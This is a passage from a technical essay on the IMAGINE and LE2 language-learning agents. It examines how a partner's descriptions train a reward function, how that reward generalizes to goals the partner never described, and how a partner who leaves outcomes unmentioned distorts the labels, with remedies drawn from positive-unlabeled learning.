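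(1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward,

where the present reward is what the learner can expect in the first patch, and the future reward is the average over all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1 and two others worth −1 each. If the guide says "take the spotted red mushroom", the learner earns 1. In later patches it takes a spotted red mushroom if there is one and otherwise picks at random, averaging 0.25 per patch. If the guide says "green is worth +2", the learner has to guess in the first patch because nothing there is green, so it earns −0.33 on average. In later patches it averages about 1.28. The instruction is better over two patches, at 0.63 per patch compared with 0.47, but the description is better over four, at 0.87 compared with 0.44.

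Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, then asked 99 people to play the guide for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. People mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more. They almost always chose true descriptions, even though exaggerating ("spots are worth +2") would have earned the tourists more according to the model.

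The advantage of descriptions partly depends on how the learner interprets instructions. Sumers and colleagues compared a learner that took each remark literally with one that also reasoned about why the guide had chosen it. This reasoning raised the expected future reward by 0.42 on average for instructions, but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. An agent that reasoned about why someone wanted the spotted red mushroom could therefore infer some of the information a description would have given.

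These results do not carry over directly to IMAGINE. The learner in the mushroom task already knows what "green" and "spotted" mean and has to find out how valuable those features are. IMAGINE's agent starts out not knowing what any word means, and nobody tells it how valuable anything is, since reaching any goal earns the same reward of 1. In both cases, though, the learner later has to act on its own, and a remark that applies only to the situation in which it was made is of little use then.

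### Do parents mostly describe?

Colas and colleagues also justify the choice by comparison with children. They write that descriptions are a key part of how parents teach language, and that parents rarely give a command followed by a reward. They cite two works, including a 1992 study by Bornstein and colleagues of how mothers in the United States, France and Japan respond to their infants. Sigaud and colleagues repeat the claim and cite, among others, Tomasello's book *Constructing a Language*. Neither paper gives figures for how often parents describe or command. The claim is also about teaching language, and parents may well talk differently when they teach a task. Sigaud and colleagues also draw on a study of task teaching, in which a tutor had to make sure that 30 children built a pyramid.

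### Steering by choosing what to mention

Sigaud and colleagues point out that a partner can guide the agent by describing some outcomes and ignoring others. If a person never mentions throwing cups, "throw cup" will not become a known goal, although the agent might still imagine it.

A partner can safely use silence to discourage a goal only before first mentioning it. Suppose the partner has said "you threw the cup" once and later wants to stop encouraging it. If the agent throws a cup again and the partner says nothing, the agent stores a failure for "throw cup". It has no way to record disapproval, so it wrongly learns that throwing a cup doesn't achieve that goal. To discourage a known goal, the partner therefore needs a signal other than silence.

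A partner who only describes what the agent has done also can't ask it to do something new, as a partner who gives commands can. Sigaud and colleagues note that IMAGINE's agent could in principle receive instructions, but that no experiment has demonstrated this.

### The cost in words

Describing is more work for the partner than answering yes or no. When the agent ends an episode holding a red cat in the top left corner, the partner has to say six sentences, about 25 words in total. At 150 words a minute, that takes ten seconds, while saying "yes" takes about one. A full training run in IMAGINE lasts about 96,000 episodes, so a person would need up to about 270 hours to describe them all, compared with 27 hours to answer yes or no.

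Even so, once the agent knows all the goals, ten seconds of description yield 192 labels, about 19 times as many per second of speech as a yes or no. The person has to watch each episode either way, so the extra talking is a smaller share of the total time. But the calculation assumes that the person checks every outcome against the whole list and never misses one, whereas most people would probably just say "you picked up the red cat".

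## Can the learned reward judge goals the partner never described?

In Playground, the learned reward can usually judge a goal the partner never described if the goal combines familiar words in a new way, but not if it contains a word the agent has never heard. How well it judges also varies a good deal between training runs. This matters because IMAGINE's partner never labels the goals the agent imagines, so the agent has to judge them with a reward function trained on other sentences.

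### Why imagined goals need a reward that generalizes

Systematic generalization means understanding familiar words in new combinations. In the standard example, from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) repeats the example and adds that human reasoning is often not perfectly systematic, so the useful question is how far a system generalizes.

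Neural networks don't automatically generalize to new combinations of familiar words. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier experiments in which networks learned to carry out the commands "jump", "run twice" and "walk twice", then failed badly on "jump twice".

Practice would be useless for an agent that imagines goals if its reward function couldn't judge them. Suppose the agent has composed the goal "grow green tree". If the reward function correctly detects when a green tree has become bigger, the policy can learn from every attempt. Otherwise, the rewards for this new combination of words are arbitrary, and the policy trains on noise.

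The policy may also generalize by itself. Colas and colleagues therefore distinguish between three abilities:

- The policy may achieve a new goal at the first attempt, without practice.
- The reward function may recognize that the agent has achieved a new goal, without any labels for it.
- The policy may improve at a new goal by practising with the reward function's verdicts. This only works if the reward function has the ability above.

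Practice can only improve the policy if the reward function correctly judges goals that the policy fails to achieve. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues suggested that its results arise because a reward function that generalizes is easier to learn than a policy that does. This is plausible because, for a goal like "grow green tree", the reward function only has to check whether a green tree is larger than it was at the start, while the policy has to find water, pick it up and carry it to the tree.

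### Five kinds of held-out goals

The 64 goals that the partner never mentions fall into five groups, each of which tests a different kind of generalization.

| What is new | Example | What the agent has heard | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour with object | grasp red tree | "grasp green tree", "grasp red cat" | 4 |
| The word itself | grasp red flower | "red", but never "flower" | 8 |
| Verb with category | grasp any animal | "grow any animal", "grasp any plant" | 4 |
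| Verb with object | grasp any fly | "grow any fly", "grasp any cat" | 4 |
| Verb with objects that respond differently | grow any plant | "grow any animal", "grasp any plant" | 44 |

The colour test covers three pairs: red tree, green dog and blue door. It is a little easier than it sounds, because the partner still describes red trees in other words. When the agent holds one, "grasp any tree" and "grasp any red thing" are both true, and both are in the training set. The reward function has therefore been trained on labels for this outcome, and only the sentence is new.

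The category test is harder because nothing in the state marks an object as an animal. The agent has to learn which objects are animals from sentences about growing, then apply that to grasping. The fly test is similar, except that flies have a marker in the state. The policy did very well in all three groups without practice.

The learned reward failed on "flower". Flowers appear in the agent's scenes, and they count as plants when the partner says "grasp any plant", but the partner never uses the word "flower". Colas and colleagues point out two ways an agent could still work out some of these goals, neither of which this agent used. For "grasp red flower", an agent could rely on "red". For "grasp any flower", it could reason that if it knows the names of all the other objects in the scene, the remaining one must be the flower.

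In the Deep Sets paper, Karch and colleagues attribute the failure to the language encoder, because an unfamiliar word disturbs its code for the whole sentence. This fits the encoder's design, in which each word has its own input connections and training never adjusts those of a word that doesn't occur in the training descriptions. "Flower" therefore adds random numbers to the encoder's running summary, which can distort its encoding of "grasp" and "red".

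This matters little while IMAGINE's agent sets its own goals, because it can't compose a goal from a word it hasn't encountered, but it would matter if someone gave the agent an instruction containing a new word. Once the partner has used the word in a description, the agent has a label to learn from.

More than two thirds of the 64 held-out goals are about growing plants, so an average over all of them mostly measures one kind of generalization.

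### How well did the reward function do?

In their supervised comparison of the two network designs, on 50,000 stored trajectories, Colas and colleagues also measured F1 on the held-out goals.

| Design | F1 on described goals | F1 on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Object by object | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Whole scene at once | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The object-by-object design was clearly better, but its F1 of 0.64 is modest. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of its "achieved" verdicts would be wrong, and it would miss about a third of the real successes. Colas and colleagues report only F1 here, so it's unclear whether false positives or false negatives were more common.

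The errors seem to be concentrated in the flower and plant goals. Karch and colleagues used the same stored trajectories to train the version of the network that scores pairs of objects. It reached an F1 of 0.94 ± 0.04 on 11 held-out "grasp" goals, which covered animals, flies and the three colour pairs but no flowers or growing. It also scored 0.97 on held-out goals that involve two objects, compared with 0.92 on the training goals of that kind, but the 0.97 comes from only two sentences.

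When the reward function learned alongside the policy, as in the full system, it generalized well to four of the five groups after about 25,000 episodes, with flowers again the exception. However, Karch and colleagues report that its F1 scores seemed to lag behind the policy's success rate on new colour pairs and on flies. That would count against the reviewer's suggestion that rewards generalize more easily than policies, but F1 and success rate are different scales. Karch and colleagues also caution that they computed F1 on stored episodes from another agent. The scores therefore may not reflect the rewards the policy was training on.

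### What does a spread of ± 0.22 mean?

The ± figures are standard deviations, which Colas and colleagues by default compute over ten training runs that differ only in their random starting points. Scores on described goals were nearly identical across runs, but on held-out goals the range within one standard deviation of the average is 0.42 to 0.86. Each agent has only one reward function, so how much it can learn from its imagined goals depends partly on chance.

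The average is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.07 over ten runs and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.80. Even the low end of that interval is well above the whole-scene network's 0.22, so the comparison between the designs still holds.

A standard deviation doesn't show whether the runs are spread evenly around 0.64 or whether some learned the rule and others missed it. Bahdanau and colleagues report two networks with the second pattern. One had an average error of 13.67% ± 9.97 on a test of new combinations, but 3 of its 15 runs almost solved the test, with an error of about 0.5%. The other averaged 2.82% ± 8.18. Nine of its ten runs were almost perfect, and the tenth had an error of 26%.

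If IMAGINE's runs look like that, there may be no agent whose reward function scores close to the average of 0.64. Training several reward functions and keeping the best would then help a great deal, but choosing the best requires labels for held-out goals, which the agent doesn't have.

### How the agent learned that plants need water

In Playground, animals grow when given food or water, while plants grow only when given water. The agent hears many sentences about growing animals and about grasping plants, but none that combines "grow" with "plant" or the name of a plant.

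Colas and colleagues first tested agents on goals like "grow any plant" before the agents had begun to imagine goals. The policy brought plants food and water equally often, as it would have done for animals. This was reasonable given what it had learned, but it works only half the time, so a policy could not succeed much more often without practice on these goals.

In one version of the experiment, the agent began to imagine goals after 6,000 episodes, in another after 48,000, and in a third never. An agent that imagines goals soon composes something like "grow green tree" and tries it. When a goal begins with "grow", the reward function checks for a change in size. If the agent brings food, the tree stays the same size and the function returns "not achieved". If the agent brings water, the tree gets bigger and the function returns "achieved". As training goes on, the policy brings water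 more often, and its success on plant goals rises above 50%. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation.

The agent used the partner's descriptions of animals to learn a test for growth, which it then applied to plants. It discovered by trial and error that plants need water, which nobody had told it.

This worked because growth increases the same number in the state, the object's size, for both animals and plants. If plants in Playground had instead sprouted leaves without getting bigger, a reward function learned from animals would have missed their growth, and the agent would have had no reward to learn from.

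The agent may also have had more help than "never told" suggests. When it says its goal is to grow a plant, the partner adds water to the scene, not food. If the partner also did this for imagined goals, as the description of its role implies, the agent did most of its practice with the right supply available.

The held-out list also doesn't include sentences like "grow any red thing", so the partner could use them. By the published grammar, that sentence is true of a red cactus that has grown. If the partner used it in such cases, the reward function had some labelled examples of growing plants, although none of the descriptions used a plant's name. The agent still had to connect "grow" with "cactus", but that is a smaller step than discovering that plants can grow.

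### What the policy gained from imagined goals

Over all 64 held-out goals, the policy's success rate was 0.51 ± 0.1 without imagined goals and 0.76 ± 0.1 with them. Colas and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.00005 for the difference.

Most of this gain must come from the plant goals. A rise of 0.25 in the average over 64 goals is equivalent to 16 goals going from certain failure to certain success. The 12 goals about colour pairs, animals and flies had little room to improve, and the agent can't imagine the eight flower goals. If the success rate was near 1 on the 12 easy goals and near 0 on the flower goals, the rate on the plant goals rose from roughly 0.47 to 0.83.

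Practicing imagined plant goals, such as "grow green tree", evidently helped the agent with plant goals it had never imagined, such as "grow red rose". In one condition, Colas and colleagues randomly discarded half of the goals the agent would have imagined. The agent did about as well on plant goals it had never imagined as on those it had, and better on both than an agent without imagination.

In another condition, they gave the agent a perfect imagination that produced exactly the 64 held-out goals, including the eight about flowers. This did no better overall than the ordinary mechanism, even though the ordinary one also produces impossible goals such as "grow red lamp". Flower goals don't help an agent whose reward function can't interpret them. Random strings of known words brought no significant gain, so the benefit of imagination doesn't come merely from training on more varied sentences.

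Colas and colleagues also replaced the policy with one that takes in the whole scene at once, while keeping the object-by-object reward function. The new policy's success rate on held-out goals was 0.17 without imagined goals and 0.15 with them, so a reward function that generalizes is not enough if the policy can't make use of it. But the whole-scene policy was a weak learner in general, reaching only 0.40 on goals the partner had described, compared with 0.95 for the object-by-object policy. The experiment therefore can't show how imagined goals would affect a policy that is competent at described goals but generalizes poorly.

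Karch and colleagues trained the object-by-object policy in scenes with three objects and then tested it with more. It still did reasonably well on described goals with up to ten objects, but its success on held-out goals fell quickly. The reward function should hold up better in crowded scenes, because an OR over ten objects works the same way as an OR over three. The policy instead adds up the contributions of all the objects, and that sum changes with their number.

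### Is it the network's structure that generalizes?

IMAGINE's reward function scores each object with the same small network and counts a goal as met if any object satisfies it. This structure matches the language of Playground, where nearly every goal is about something happening to a single object. Bahdanau and colleagues studied how much such a match matters.

Their networks were shown small images, each containing five scattered letters and digits, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The task is close to a goal-achievement test, since the network is given a scene and a sentence and judges whether the sentence is true. Guessing would be wrong half the time. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first symbol with only one second symbol, and the test used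 all the other pairs.

Two of the four general-purpose networks tested never learned to answer all the questions, even when training covered every pair. The other two, MAC and FiLM, were nearly perfect in that case, but in the hardest version they were wrong 14% and 35% of the time. A network built from modules did almost perfectly. Two of its modules each handled one of the symbols, and a third handled the relation between them.

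The same modules connected in a chain did little better than guessing on new pairs. So dividing a network into modules is not enough, and they also have to be connected in a way that suits the question. When Bahdanau and colleagues had the network learn which of the two arrangements to use, the outcome depended heavily on the starting point. With one type of module, the final error was 32% when the network began with a 10% leaning towards the right arrangement, and 0.2% when it began with a 90% leaning.

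This suggests that IMAGINE generalizes partly because its designers chose a structure that fits Playground's sentences. A NeurIPS reviewer cited Bahdanau's paper and asked Colas and colleagues to compare their network with others designed for systematic generalization. The published version compares it only with networks that take in the whole scene.

### New combinations of place and time

Goals that involve places or the past fit IMAGINE's structure less neatly. Karch and colleagues tested combinations of this kind with classifiers that judge a whole episode, using a language of 53 words and 2,672 sentences.

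The first test left a random 15% of sentences out of training. The best transformers had an F1 of 1.0 on simple sentences about grasping, 0.96 on sentences that involved either places or time, and 0.89 on those that involved both. This test was lenient because a sentence left out at random is usually similar to some in the training data.

In a harder test they removed every sentence that contained certain combinations of words:

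| Removed from training | Still in training | Result for the best transformers |
|---|---|---|
| "red cat", "blue door", "green cactus" | These colours and objects in other pairs | Solved |
| "grow" with any plant | "grow" with animals | Solved |
| "right of" | "left of", "right most" | Much lower, with large differences between runs |
| "was left of" | "left of", other relations with "was" | Much lower, with large differences between runs |
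| "was grasp" | "grasp", other verbs with "was" | Near zero unless the network summarizes the sentence first |

The first two rows resemble IMAGINE's tests, and the classifiers passed both, which gives those results some independent support. These classifiers were transformers that kept a separate record of each object. Transformers that merged all the objects at each moment struggled even with the colour pairs. To check that the classifiers weren't merely spotting a familiar word, Karch and colleagues paired sentences with episodes that contained the right object or action but didn't make the sentence true. Scores fell by less than 5%.

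On the "was grasp" test, classifiers that compared each word directly with the scene had F1 scores near zero. Karch and colleagues suggest that these networks had linked "grasp" directly to the marker for a held object, and that adding "was" did not change that link. Networks that first compressed the sentence into a single list of numbers scored 0.45 to 0.71 higher on average, depending on the transformer, but 0.14 to 0.20 lower on "right of".

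IMAGINE also compresses its sentences in this way, so it might handle an unfamiliar past tense fairly well and an unfamiliar spatial relation less well, but its own language has no past tense or spatial relations. Its good results on new combinations apply to goals about a single object in the present, where the classifiers of Karch and colleagues also did best.

### How much depends on clean object features?

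Playground gives the agent the exact type, colour, size and position of each object, whereas an agent with a camera would have to find and identify the objects in an image. Karch and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have to encode these features, and suggest combining their networks with methods that learn to pick out objects without supervision. Colas and colleagues make the same suggestion for IMAGINE.

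*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) gives some idea of how much the clean features help. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained models to answer questions about computer-generated images. In one of their three worlds, objects vary in shape, size and material, which gives 192 possible objects. They kept 20% of these for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the full set, so the models had seen every property in training but none of the test combinations.

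They also trained an "oracle", which received a list of each object's true properties instead of the image. The agent in Playground receives similar input.

| Share of possible objects in training | Oracle given the true properties | Best model using features from DINOv2, a pre-trained image network |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 100% | 85% |
| 20% | struggled to reach 80% | 56% |

Having to recognize objects in images lowered performance by about 15 percentage points when the training data were varied, and by more than 20 when they contained few combinations of properties. But the oracle, which was given clean features, also lost about 20 points when the training data became less varied. Clean features therefore remove one source of error but don't guarantee that a model learns to recombine properties.

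In Playground, the partner's sentences cover 90 of the 96 pairs of a colour and an object type, all except the three held-out pairs and the three involving flowers. This broad coverage makes it easier to learn colours separately from object types. A person teaching a robot at home might only ever mention the red cup and the blue plate. The robot would then have little reason to separate "red" from "cup", even if its sensors were perfect.

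Kapl and colleagues also found that variety mattered more than quantity. In nearly every case, a model trained on about 40% of the images from the most varied set did at least as well as one trained on all the images from the next most varied set. If this carries over to learning from descriptions, a partner would do better to describe many different outcomes than the same few repeatedly.

Their comparison of image features is also relevant to IMAGINE's design. Some of their models split the image into separate objects before answering, while others used the ordinary features of a pre-trained image network. In the world with 192 objects, splitting the image raised accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points when the model answering the questions was small. With a larger model, the ordinary features led to more accurate answers when the training data were varied, and the two approaches were about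 as accurate as each other when they weren't.

Separating the objects helped most when data, variety or computing power was scarce. An agent that learns a language from scratch from one partner's descriptions has little data and often little variety, which may be why the whole-scene network did so badly in Playground. A larger network with more experience might well narrow the gap.

### Newer reward models

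IMAGINE's agent started with no language, but many robot reward models built since 2025 start from networks already trained on large collections of images and text. These networks have already encountered the word "flower", so IMAGINE's failure on new words is much less of a problem for them. The harder question is whether these models can judge goals that pair a familiar verb with an object they have never seen it applied to.

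*ReWiND* (2025) presents a reward function for robots that is meant to reward variations of a task for which it has no demonstrations. It trains on an initial set of demonstrations and predicts from a video and an instruction how far the task has progressed. During training, a video paired with the wrong instruction counts as zero progress. These mismatched pairs serve as negative examples, like the failures that IMAGINE's agent infers from its partner's silence.

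Recent tests of such models mostly vary something other than the combination of words. *RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 models as judges of real robot attempts and finds large, uneven gaps when the robot or scene changes. It also finds that even small reward errors can noticeably affect how much a policy improves.

The benchmark in *D&A* (2026) covers 14 tasks on a two-armed robot, including building a five-block tower and sorting candy. Each task has one handwritten instruction and nine AI-generated paraphrases, which gives 560 pairs of an episode and an instruction. The paraphrases test whether a reward model recognizes a goal when the wording changes. IMAGINE's held-out goals instead test whether it recognizes new goals described in familiar words.

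Two other studies from 2025 do test new combinations, but they examine different parts of the agent. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a system on 18 simulated robot tasks, each with a verb and an object, and tests it on nine tasks that either recombine known words or mix known and unknown ones. The system learns to predict how the environment will change, and it trains for another 250,000 steps on each test task, so the results don't measure how well it would judge a new goal without further training.

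*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to translate each instruction into a logical formula that combines skills the agent has already learned. Over 162 tasks, the agent learned faster than one without this structure. But a version that used the older model GPT-3.5 did no better than the baselines even after two million steps. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5 generalizes less well from examples than GPT-4. In this system, the language model supplies most of the generalization to new sentences.

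Pre-trained models also make the test harder to run. Colas and colleagues could be sure their agent had never encountered "grasp red tree", because they wrote every sentence the partner could say. If a network has trained on a large part of the internet, a researcher can choose an unusual combination but can rarely be certain the network has never encountered it.

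## What happens when the partner leaves things out?

LE2 and IMAGINE treat a known goal as failed when the partner doesn't mention it. That is safe when the partner is a script that reports every achieved outcome, but a person watching a robot would miss many of them. If the person skips more than half at random, the reward function can come to reject every success. IMAGINE's way of drawing training batches happens to prevent much of this damage, but it doesn't help when the omissions follow a pattern.

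### Absent or silent

When the partner watches an episode but mentions only some of what happened, the agent wrongly stores the rest as failures. When the partner is away and the software knows it, the agent stores no labels for that episode, so it has less data, but all of it is correct.

Suppose the agent ends 1,000 of its 96,000 episodes holding a red cat. One partner misses a random 90% of the episodes but leaves nothing out when present. The other watches every episode but mentions the red cat only one time in ten.

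| Labels stored for "grasp red cat" | Partner away 90% of the time | Partner mentions one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 9,500 | 95,900 |
| "Failures" that were really successes | 0 | 900 |

The second partner supplies ten times as much data and no more successes, and 90% of the real successes now carry the wrong label.

The software can distinguish silence from absence only if it knows whether anyone was watching. If a person leaves the room without telling the robot, it treats their absence as silence about every goal it knows. In Playground the agent could probably detect an absence, because an exhaustive partner would nearly always be able to mention the zone where the agent ended the episode. With a real person, a switch that signals "I'm watching" would be enough. A language model acting as the partner can overlook goals the agent achieved, and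 it then counts as silent rather than absent.

### What a classifier learns from a forgetful partner

Let p(s) be the probability that state s fulfils a goal, and suppose the partner never says anything false and mentions each achieved outcome with the same probability c. The partner mentions the goal only if the agent achieved it and the partner also remembers to say so, which gives

P(mentioned | s) = c × p(s).

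The classifier is trained on whether the partner mentioned the goal, not on whether the agent achieved it. With enough data, it therefore learns the probability of a mention, which is the probability of success multiplied by c, the fraction of successes the partner mentions. Elkan and Noto (2008) proved this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* for any classifier trained with a random sample of the successes as positive examples and everything else as negative.

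Suppose c = 0.4 and the agent ends ten episodes holding a red cat, which the partner mentions in four of them. The classifier receives ten nearly identical states, four labelled 1 and six labelled 0. The score that best fits these labels is 0.4, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the reward function classifies the goal as not achieved. It does the same for every goal in every state, because p(s) can't exceed 1 and the score therefore can't exceed 0.4.

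This would stop practice as well as rewards, because hindsight relabelling needs goals that the reward function accepts. Without such goals, the agent has only zero rewards to learn from.

In a world like Playground, the state shows whether the agent is holding a red cat, so p(s) is either 0 or 1 and the score is either 0 or c. The classifier would therefore change abruptly as c falls. At c = 0.6 it judges every state correctly, and at c = 0.4 it misses every success. Where the state leaves some doubt, milder forgetfulness also causes misses. At c = 0.8, for example, the classifier accepts a state only if p(s) is above 0.625, rather than 0.5. A real network trained on limited data would change less abruptly, but it would still err toward missing successes.

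### Why IMAGINE's training batches soften the effect

The calculation assumes that the classifier trains on episodes in the proportions in which they occurred. LE2 and IMAGINE change those proportions by resampling, so that successes make up at least 20% of each goal's examples. The resampling was meant to compensate for the rarity of successes, but it also compensates for omissions.

If the agent achieves a goal in 50 of 1,000 episodes and the partner mentions 20 of them, the other 30 are stored with the 950 real failures, so about 3% of the stored failures are actually successes. A batch of 100 examples for this goal then contains 20 mentioned successes and 80 stored failures, two or three of which are unmentioned successes. A state that clearly fulfils the goal is labelled 1 about 20 times for every 2.4 times it is labelled 0, so the classifier's best score for it is 0.89.

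In general, if π is the share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal, the score for a clear success is

0.2 ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − c)π ÷ (1 − cπ)].

With c = 0.4 this gives:

| Share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal | Score without resampling | Score with 20% successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

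The score falls below 0.5 once the agent achieves the goal in more than about 36% of episodes. For goals achieved in less than a quarter of episodes, the score stays above 0.5 however forgetful the partner is, as long as the partner mentions the goal often enough to provide varied examples.

So the goals at risk are the ones the agent reaches often. An agent that spreads its attempts over 190 goals is unlikely to reach "grasp red cat" in a third of its episodes, but it might well end a third of them on the left side of the square. A robot with a short list of goals would be more at risk, and the risk would grow as it improved, because it would reach each goal it mastered more often, moving that goal down the table.

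Resampling also raises the scores of doubtful states. For the goal achieved in 5% of episodes, a state with only a one-in-five chance of fulfilling it would just pass the cut-off. This can cause the opposite error, rewarding the agent for something it hasn't done.

### People don't forget at random

People mention what they find worth mentioning, so whether they report an outcome depends on what else happened. Using the same value of c for every outcome instead assumes that the partner forgets at random.

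Suppose a person describes what an agent does in Playground. When the agent ends an episode in the top left corner with an empty gripper, the person says "you went top left", because there is nothing else to say. When it ends there holding a red cat, they say "you grasped the red cat" and don't mention the corner. Among episodes that end in the top left, the label for "go top left" is therefore 1 when the gripper is empty and 0 when it is full. A classifier that fits these labels well will learn to count the goal as reached only when the agent is in that corner with an empty gripper.

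Random omissions lower all the scores by the same factor. Elkan and Noto point out that a classifier trained on such data still ranks examples correctly, so a lower cut-off can correct its yes-or-no decisions. Omissions that follow a pattern can change the ranking. Suppose the person mentions the corner 90% of the time when the gripper is empty and 10% of the time when it is full. An agent that is clearly in the corner holding a cat gets a score of 0.1. An agent near the edge of the corner with an empty gripper gets 0.27, even though a person would count it as inside only 30% of the time. Any cut-off low enough to accept the first state also accepts the second.

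Oversampling doesn't solve this either. It multiplies the odds of every state by the same factor, so the order stays wrong.

Two other habits would cause similar problems. People tend to use the specific word, saying "you picked up the cat" rather than "you picked up a living thing". The agent would then record a failure for "grasp any living thing", even though picking up the cat should help teach it that category. People also stop remarking on things they have seen many times. They will mention the first plant the agent grows but may not mention the fiftieth, so successes at that goal may be labeled as failures just as the policy becomes reliable.

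Omissions also distort checks on the reward function, because these checks use the same labels. One example is the F1 score on held-out episodes that determines when IMAGINE stops an update. If a partner mentions 40% of successes at random, a flawless classifier has a recall of 1 on those episodes but a precision of only 0.4, because the partner mentioned only 40% of the successes it detected. Its F1 score is 0.57. With the person who leaves out the corner, a classifier that has learned the wrong rule about the empty gripper would score higher than one that has correctly learned "top left", because the wrong rule better predicts the person's remarks. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such scores, but the correction requires knowing what share of the unlabelled examples are successes.

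### What IMAGINE's agents did with less feedback

Colas and colleagues tested four kinds of reduced feedback on agents that imagined goals, with five training runs for each kind. They compared these agents with ones that never imagined goals but had a full-time, exhaustive partner.

| Partner | Success on held-out goals, compared with the agents that never imagined goals |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive, present in 10% of episodes throughout training | About the same |
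| Exhaustive, present only in the first 10% of episodes | Significantly better |
| One positive and one negative description in every episode | About the same |
| One positive and one negative description in half the episodes | About the same |

With a full-time partner, imagining goals had raised the success rate on held-out goals from 0.51 to 0.76. In three of the four tests, the agents lost about that much. The first row is still a decent result, because those agents did as well as the comparison group while receiving a tenth of the descriptions.

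The first two rows involve the same number of described episodes, roughly 9,600, so timing explains the difference. When the partner comes early, the agent has all its labels after 9,600 episodes and can practise for the other 86,000 with the best reward function it will have. When the partner comes and goes, only about 960 of the agent's first 9,600 episodes have been described. The early labels come from an unskilled policy that produces few difficult successes, but that evidently mattered less than having the labels early. This suggests that a person with only a few hours would help more with one long session at the start than with short visits.

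"About the same" is imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs varied as much as in the main experiments (a standard deviation of about 0.1), a comparison of five runs with ten would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.12. The tests also didn't compare agents with and without imagination under the same reduced partner, so they don't show whether imagining goals still helped when feedback was scarce.

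An earlier version of the paper looked at the described goals instead. Colas and colleagues varied how often the partner was present, from every episode down to 5% of them, and also tried the partner that gives two descriptions. They concluded that learning is robust to both changes if the agent collects enough data for a good reward function.

### Did the tests include omissions stored as failures?

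The first two tests covered the partner's absence, which produces no false labels. In the last two, the partner makes one positive remark per episode, which leaves out most true outcomes. It also names one goal that the agent did not achieve, so these tests don't measure omission alone.

Under IMAGINE's usual rule, the agent infers failures from the partner's silence, so the partner has no need to name one. The partner named one anyway in this test, which suggests that Colas and colleagues switched the rule off and had the agent store only the two labels it received. If so, these agents had much less data than usual but no false failures, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of storing omissions as failures. Colas and colleagues describe the rule and the test separately and don't explain how they fit together.

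If the labelling rule stayed on, the agents coped with a very forgetful partner. When six sentences are true and the partner picks one, c is about 0.17, so no success would pass the cut-off without resampling. With IMAGINE's resampling, which makes successes 20% of each batch, a clear success at a goal achieved in 5% of episodes would still score about 0.86. The agents would then have coped in large part because of the make-up of the batches, and a system that copied IMAGINE's labelling rule without its resampling could fail with the same partner. Whether or not the rule stayed on, the partner was a script, so the tests don't cover a person who leaves things out because they don't find them interesting.

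Agents did about equally well with an exhaustive partner present in 10% of episodes as with a partner who gave two descriptions per episode, although the first supplied up to 1.8 million labels over a training run and the second about 192,000. The numbers of positive labels are much closer. At six true sentences per episode, the first partner would supply about 58,000, compared with about 96,000 from the second. This fits the idea that examples of success are scarce and that most inferred failures add little.

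### Correcting the score

Researchers have worked on this problem for other reasons, and at least three of their remedies could apply to a partner who leaves things out, but nobody has tried them in IMAGINE or LE2.

If the score is c times its correct value, as in the formula, the simplest remedy is to divide it by c or, equivalently, to lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5c. With c = 0.4, the cut-off becomes 0.2.

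This requires an estimate of c. Elkan and Noto use a simple one, the average score of held-out examples with a positive label. The true probability of success for those examples is 1, so their scores should equal c. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled 20% of the positives, which makes the true c 0.2. Their estimate from only 20 labelled examples was 0.193.

They also describe a way to retrain the classifier. Each labelled success counts as a success with a weight of 1. Each unlabelled example goes in twice, once as a success with weight w and once as a failure with weight 1 − w, where

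w = [(1 − c) ÷ c] × [g ÷ (1 − g)]

and g is the first classifier's score. With c = 0.4, an unmentioned episode that scores 0.4 gets w = 1, so the second classifier treats it entirely as a success. One that scores 0.1 gets w = 0.17, and one that scores 0 remains a failure. Elkan and Noto tested the two methods on protein records, looking for members of a specialised database among 4,906 unlabelled records, of which 348 turned out to belong there. Both methods did better than the best earlier method.

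For a robot's partner, a program would have to estimate c separately for each goal, since people may always report a broken cup but rarely a moved chair. It would have few examples for a new goal. It would also have to undo the effect of resampling first, because the method needs scores that are accurate probabilities. The method also assumes that the mentioned successes are a random sample of all successes, but people choose what to mention based on what they find noteworthy.

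### Treating silence as "don't know"

Another approach is to stop labelling unmentioned episodes as failures. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied this to robots that learn from an expert's demonstrations. The standard method trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, using the agent's behaviour as negative examples, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. This is reasonable while the agent is incompetent, but once the agent starts succeeding, the classifier is trained to reject successes and learns to use irrelevant differences to do so.

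Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's experience as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Their loss, apart from a small allowance for noise in each batch, is

η × L₁(K) + max(0, L₀(A) − η × L₀(K)).

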